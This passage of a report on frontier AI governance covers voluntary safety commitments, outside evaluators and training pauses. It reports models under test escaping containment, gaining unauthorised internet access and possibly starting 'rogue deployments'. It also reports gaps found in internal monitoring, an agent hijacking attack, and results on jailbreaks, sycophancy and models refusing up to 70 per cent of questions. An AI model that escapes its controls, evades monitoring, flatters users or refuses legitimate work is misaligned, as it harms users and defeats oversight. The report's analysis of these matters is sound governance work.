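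No company earned every point, and the average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Eight companies made no audio or image models and passed by default |
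| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum; two shared non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven documented internal red-teaming; two covered every listed risk |
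| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven scored zero |

The paper gives two different figures for protecting model weights because its text lists Palantir among the companies scoring zero, while its tables give it full marks.

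A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence; the company may still have acted. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its protections for model weights secret. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that, for each security indicator, at least one company had publicly met it, so others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

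The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. When a promise was vaguely worded, the researchers gave credit for a minimal step even if the company's other actions contradicted the promise. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of sexual exploitation.

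Public reporting is the fairest test of whether the companies kept their promises, because they had specifically promised to disclose. Eleven of the 16 published no adequate report of safety evaluations for their main model, but a company could reply that its model was not powerful enough for the commitment to cover it.

Some companies judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing non-public information. Salesforce cited its payments to people who find security flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic, by contrast, published a page listing the steps it had taken to meet each commitment. The researchers recommend that every company do something similar, for example in a report six months after signing.

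Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check, made on the first anniversary of the commitments, in which Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, marking AI-generated content and safety research, but less on information sharing and reporting. The two checks largely agree, although they used different evidence.

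### Frameworks and missing reports after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because they required a document by a certain date. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, when researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best features of all twelve would have reached 52 per cent. The signatories had promised to define intolerable risk and to stop if they could not avoid it, but most companies had set no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, and most had not specified which capabilities would lead them to halt development.

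Developers also need to apply their frameworks to actual releases, and several releases in 2025 caused disputes. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a safety report about three weeks later. The company described the first version as experimental and said the report would follow. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

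xAI had the weakest record of the three. It met the February 2025 deadline with a draft and said that it would finish the framework within three months, but it took until August. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. An adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The public could not see the results at the time, and the company published a report only in August.

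Google and OpenAI disputed whether the promise applied, without denying that a report was late or absent. Words such as "experimental" and "frontier" made that argument possible. A better-drafted promise would define the moment of release, for example as the first time anyone outside the company can use a model.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AISN #83* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the document and gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman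 for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

The text fits on one page. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and it sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment. Its controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they must keep models from hacking into other systems.
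2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the hacking clause was clearly a response to them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

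Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that their models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. That argument is hard to reconcile with the third layer, under which outsiders are supposed to assess how the companies control their models.

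Reactions differed even among the people involved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg also described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions of AI governance open.

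Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the voluntary approach. Duball quotes his view that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race's dynamics can reduce the danger. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but her question is fair. The clause on external assessment requires independence without defining it, so a company might choose an auditor that relies on it for income.

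The auditor also has the narrow task of assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could find that a weak control works as designed. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards, but the signatories had not yet agreed on standards for AI when they signed.

Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be precise, suited to each company's role, and open to public verification. The accord improves on the 2023 promises in one respect, since external assessment makes some verification possible. However, none of its four layers requires a company to publish what the auditors find, whereas the 2023 signatories had at least promised public reports. Terms such as "robust" remain undefined, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same commitments as companies that mainly build models.

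The accord had no deadlines for about nine weeks, until the administration's AI task force and the six companies set the first ones on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company has until 31 December to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor. There is still no penalty for being late. The companies also set January dates for standards on controls and for board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

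Several signatories have since made further promises. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had joined Microsoft and others in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Each new list gives outsiders another public commitment to compare with a company's conduct, often worded differently from the last.

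### Which practices the promises changed

A high score does not show that a promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and they had no comparable scores from before July 2023, so they could not separate the effect of the promises from what the companies would have done anyway. They recommend that future signatories report on this effect.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company has to advertise its product. The White House commitments probably also had little effect on whether companies marked AI-generated content. Six of the eight companies that made audio or image models sat on the steering committee of a coalition for labelling the origin of content, which technology and media companies had founded in 2021, two years before the commitments.

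Companies that signed earlier scored higher, which suggests that careful companies were more willing to make promises. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better.

A similar doubt applies to the safety association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, and that Amazon and Meta joined the following year. These six members averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The association has published guidance meant partly to help companies keep their promises, so membership may have improved their conduct. But it is just as likely that companies with large safety teams were more inclined to join.

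The best evidence that a promise changed behaviour comes from the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the summit, so the promise cannot explain theirs. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in early February 2025, within days of the deadline, and xAI released its draft at the same time. The promise probably explains why these four competitors acted in the same fortnight. Their frameworks could also become more than voluntary, because California later required large developers to publish documents of this kind. However, SaferAI's low scores suggest that the deadline did more to get companies to publish frameworks than to make those frameworks demanding.

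Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had adopted several of the accord's practices before they signed it, and that leading developers already had internal controls. OpenAI's board, for example, had had a safety committee since 2024. OpenAI's July break-ins showed that existing controls had not always worked. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that people inside OpenAI had warned of safety problems months before the first break-ins, and that executives had dismissed the warnings.

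The promise to hire external auditors will be a better test of the accord's effect, because it now has a deadline and some large developers never made it. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord. If the six signatories hire auditors by 31 December and those two companies do not, the accord will probably be the reason. If all eight do, pressure from customers, insurers or courts could explain it equally well.

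## Sharing safety findings and opening up to outside testers

Rivals can also cooperate by telling one another what has gone wrong with their models and by letting outsiders test them for more problems. The benefits are easier to observe than those of a general promise, because a warning about a particular flaw can lead to a fix.

### Warnings between competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and four other American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association. In March 2025 all six agreed to share three kinds of information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is flaws in their models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The second is warnings about people trying to steal or tamper with models. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone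 make a biological weapon.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a warning can save a competitor from discovering the problem through an attack. The Forum began by sharing material its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies heard about them.

The agreement lets members use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and designing tests. A member may use a rival's warning to build a better test but not a more capable model. This limit is hard to enforce because engineers will remember what they read about a rival's model.

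By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had told each other about security flaws and shared safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum used these exchanges to write guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says the exchanges also made members' models safer. This is plausible, but the Forum did not identify a flaw that any member had fixed or count the findings exchanged.

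Some of this secrecy is deliberate. The Forum argues that companies stop sharing when they fear a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of an advantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary exchange separate from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that companies also need clearer guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export-control law. Sharing is also limited because xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, though the Forum has said it intends to try sharing with non-member companies.

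### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour. Each relaxed some of the usual safeguards on its own models and tested the other's with evaluations it had developed in-house. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies published their results that August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025).

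In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more things up. The Claude models were good at keeping their operators' instructions secret but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users when it should not have.

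The exercise showed that competitors could test each other's models and publish unflattering results. It is harder to show that the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 improved on several of these problems, but it released GPT-5 about three weeks before the results appeared, so the exercise can explain little of the improvement.

This cooperation continued despite a commercial dispute. *Wired* reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) that Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off its general access to Claude, but promised to keep access open for safety evaluations. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, but no second round of the same kind appears to have followed. One possible reason comes from *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the non-profit evaluator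 METR, writes that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, both socially and legally, and that attempts have run into difficulty.

### Government testers

A government institute has no competing model to sell, and it can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. Britain founded the first such institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers give the institutes access to their models, often before release, and the institutes report weaknesses back.

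OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The American testers found two previously unknown security flaws. They combined these with a way of hijacking the agent to take control of the computers it could reach, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

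Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a jailbreak so general that the company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking responsive, but each links a specific outside finding to a specific change, which the Forum's account does not.

The institutes also publish findings about what models can do. Meserole told Congress that a version of GPT-5.5 had solved a complex simulated cyberattack built by the British institute. Many developers work with the American institute voluntarily. Meserole cites a *Guardian* report from May 2026 on a deal between the US government and technology companies to review models before their public release.

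Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of the institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. Members have run the same tests on the same models in different languages, and found that small differences in method can change the result. Two countries in an agreement that depends on testing could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether it was safe. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warns that inconsistent methods among private evaluators also make results hard to compare, and that testers who examine only a model may miss what the software around it lets it do.

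### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model reveals little about how a company trains its models or uses them internally. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI therefore let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Later that year, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which METR described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). OpenAI then extended that monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

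Anthropic went further that autumn by taking in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who have ongoing access to a company, much as an employee does. Amodei had proposed them for every frontier developer in his September plan for pacing, and had committed Anthropic to taking them in without waiting for rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes reports that the team has six people, with company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

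Three weeks later METR published an assessment that it had started in August, before the announcement. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

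METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 in the private version of the same report and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

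The threshold mattered because Anthropic had set it as an early warning for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. People who read only the public report could not have seen how close the decision was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's assessment led many people to expect faster progress.

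### Who controls the evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in each category.

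Critics doubt that an evaluator in this position can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks auditors with such ties would have to step aside. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority.

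METR's own account of its earlier work supports part of this criticism. In the four-company pilot, any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with developers.

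Since then, METR's dependence on Anthropic has not kept it from criticising the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly found that the evidence in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's own conclusion, and criticised the company's reliance on a small staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access that autumn. METR also took no payment for the acceleration assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But nobody yet knows what would happen if an evaluator's findings threatened a major release.

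Funding could become a larger problem as evaluation work grows. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping customers deploy AI, so it has a stake in deployment continuing. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

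Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers need not trust their judgement. Other developers could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in a company could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A subpoena could reveal much more, but if the Forum is right about why companies share information, it could also make them less willing to share it voluntarily.

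### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are newer methods that rest on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers.

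The companies told the US government promptly and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. Both also brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

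According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement did not announce a pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued for continuing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026).

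Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop looking for existing weaknesses in the mathematics, attackers elsewhere may find them first, while defenders lose time they could have used to replace the vulnerable systems.

The strength of this argument depends on how soon others would have found the weaknesses. Continued research gives defenders a head start if others were about to find them, but if that would have taken many years, the research creates a secret that thieves can steal before the world has changed its systems. The reported request also allowed a small team to continue, so the dispute may be more about who should do the research, and under whose supervision, than about whether to do it.

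Secrecy also makes defenders' work harder. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies named no affected algorithm, and objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the private holders of this knowledge. The government's warnings of 2 December were also hard to reconcile. Three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA alone described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. An engineer outside this group cannot tell which systems to replace first. The best argument for secrecy is that naming the algorithm would also tell attackers where to look, and that the advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography is sound without the name.

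### Leaks and free riders

Every outsider who receives sensitive information is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part of its network that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would be an even more attractive target.

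Sharing safety findings can also reveal how close a race is, even if nothing is stolen. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, knowing this can lead closely matched rivals to cut safety when a small advantage reliably decides the winner. METR's assessment contained this kind of information. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. The data on internal models ruled that out. Anthropic's redactions hid how it had accelerated, but rivals still learned that it had. This might give them a reason to hurry, or it might equally strengthen the case for slowing down together.

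Free riders are companies that use others' findings and contribute none. A developer could save money on testing by waiting for competitors to publish, and spend the savings on more capable models. The Forum limits this by sharing only among members. That protects contributors but keeps warnings from outside developers, who may need them most. A free rider that fixes a dangerous flaw is safer than a company that never hears about it, especially if the flawed model could harm people everywhere. Cotra notes that developers already learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, and that the usual problem is too little detail.

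### Why restraint is harder to share

A company that shares a jailbreak gives up much less than one that stops training. Suppose a company that sends a warning loses 1 unit of value in staff time and competitive advantage, and the recipient gains 4. The sender also gains 0.5, because a disaster at one developer would damage the whole industry. If two companies warn each other, each gains 3.5. If only one sends a warning, it loses 0.5 and the other gains 4. If neither does, both get 0.

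With these invented numbers, sharing is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one. If each company stops sharing for good once the other stops, both do better by continuing whenever the chance of another round is above one in eight. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to skip safety tests, that chance had to be at least one half. Developers also find new flaws all the time, so they have many small rounds to build trust, unlike in a race that one side might win outright.

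Sharing is also much easier for other companies to verify than a promise to stop training. A company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model the same day, and the Forum can withhold future warnings from a member that abuses them. A company that pauses training cannot stop a rival from using the time to catch up.

Part of this advantage exists only because companies choose what to share. If a company hides its worst failure, its partners may think it never had one. Developers have been most willing to exchange jailbreaks and security flaws, and Anthropic was least willing to release research details that might speed up competitors. Yet a credible agreement to slow down would need some of those details, including how fast each company was progressing and how it was using its computing power.

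## Slowing down alone, conditionally or together

A developer whose models are becoming dangerous faster than it can make them safe can slow down whatever its rivals do, which is called unilateral restraint. Conditional restraint is a promise to hold back if rivals do the same or if some other stated event occurs. Coordinated restraint is an agreement among rivals to slow down over the same period. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training unilaterally and written conditional clauses into their safety policies, and the heads of both companies were calling for shared limits on the pace of AI.

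### Pausing without waiting for rivals

A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as the July break-ins showed. A company that stops risky training removes that source of danger whatever its rivals do, and it can use the time to repair its safeguards. The argument for pausing alone also assumes that rivals will not cancel the gain by pulling ahead with weaker precautions. This is its weakest premise, though it matters more for some dangers than for others. Better containment makes OpenAI's agents less likely to escape even if no rival improves its own. But if the danger is that somebody will soon build an AI that nobody can control, a pause by one company may only change who builds it.

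OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first pause. Right after the break-ins, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored them case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the newest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

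OpenAI used the time to isolate risky programs from the internet, so that a single break-in would no longer be enough to get out. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models above a certain capability used tools. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff are expected to stop the activity if the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a real one within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This extra computing may restrain the company for longer than the pause did, because monitoring continues after training resumes.

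The August pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model that had alarmed it. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it within days, with stronger safeguards.

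The second pause began on 20 September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed this against unauthorised behaviour.

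During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Training resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are concrete changes, but OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met it.

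Outsiders noticed the same weakness in August. Liu describes commenters who asked what evidence would let them check OpenAI's judgement, and others who suspected that companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. That suspicion is less convincing because OpenAI had much to lose commercially by stopping. Its revenue grew 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic earned far more. On the other hand, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Any capacity freed by a training pause therefore had another profitable use.

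There is little sign that either pause led rivals to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued four days before OpenAI's August announcement that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces this to two incidents Anthropic had reported in late July. Anthropic therefore had its own reasons to pause, and its pause could not have encouraged rivals to join because they heard about it only afterwards.

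Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument against slowing down is strongest when a company stops alone, because the systems it would be defending against continue to improve.

### Promises that depend on rivals

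A conditional promise is meant to spare a company the disadvantage of slowing down first. The company holds back only if its rivals do, so it gives up nothing if they race. Two companies in a stag hunt could both hold back safely by making such promises. But this relies on a weak assumption, that each can tell whether the other has met the condition. If they cannot, both may wait for proof that never comes, or one may conclude too quickly that the other has cheated.

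OpenAI made an unusual promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI kept this promise, it would work with the leading project during the most dangerous part of a race. However, OpenAI would decide which rivals shared its values and how close they were to AGI.

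OpenAI's later safety framework contains a clause that works in the opposite direction. In April 2025 the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

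These limits make the clause hard to use without anyone noticing, but they may not stop safety standards from falling. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 10 on some scale, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4. If each of the three may drop to just above the least careful rival, all three could end up near 5 without breaking their own rules. The requirement that overall risk not rise could prevent this, but each company judges only its own change, which may look small compared with the damage already done.

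Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed from a firm pledge to a conditional one. The first version, in September 2023, set out the precautions required at each level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, explain that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. A revision in October 2024 made the tests and safeguards more flexible but kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate protection. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards, so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders under that standard. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause.

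Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, explains why the company abandoned its earlier pledge, which applied whether or not other developers took the same precautions. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful would lose the ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it abandoned the pledge because of a conflict it expected. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

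Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors. The two promises that could require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

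| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
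| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

The last row is the gap in the policy, and it is the situation people usually have in mind when they worry about a race. The requirement that *all* competitors be careful is also hard to meet. If Anthropic had a 90 per cent chance of finding strong evidence of good safety measures at any one rival, and the cases were independent, the condition would hold 81 per cent of the time with two rivals but only 59 per cent with five. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Even its own position can be hard to judge, as shown by its disagreement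 with METR over the speed of its research.

Conditional promises can lead companies to hold back together or to give up together. For example, company A will hold back whatever the others do, B will if at least one other company does, C if at least two others do, and D if at least three others do. A starts, B joins it, C and D follow, and all four hold back. If A later gives up, only two others are still holding back besides D, so D leaves. That leaves C with only B, so C leaves too, and then B does the same because it is alone. The outcome depends on whether A holds back, since the conditional promises are the same in both cases.

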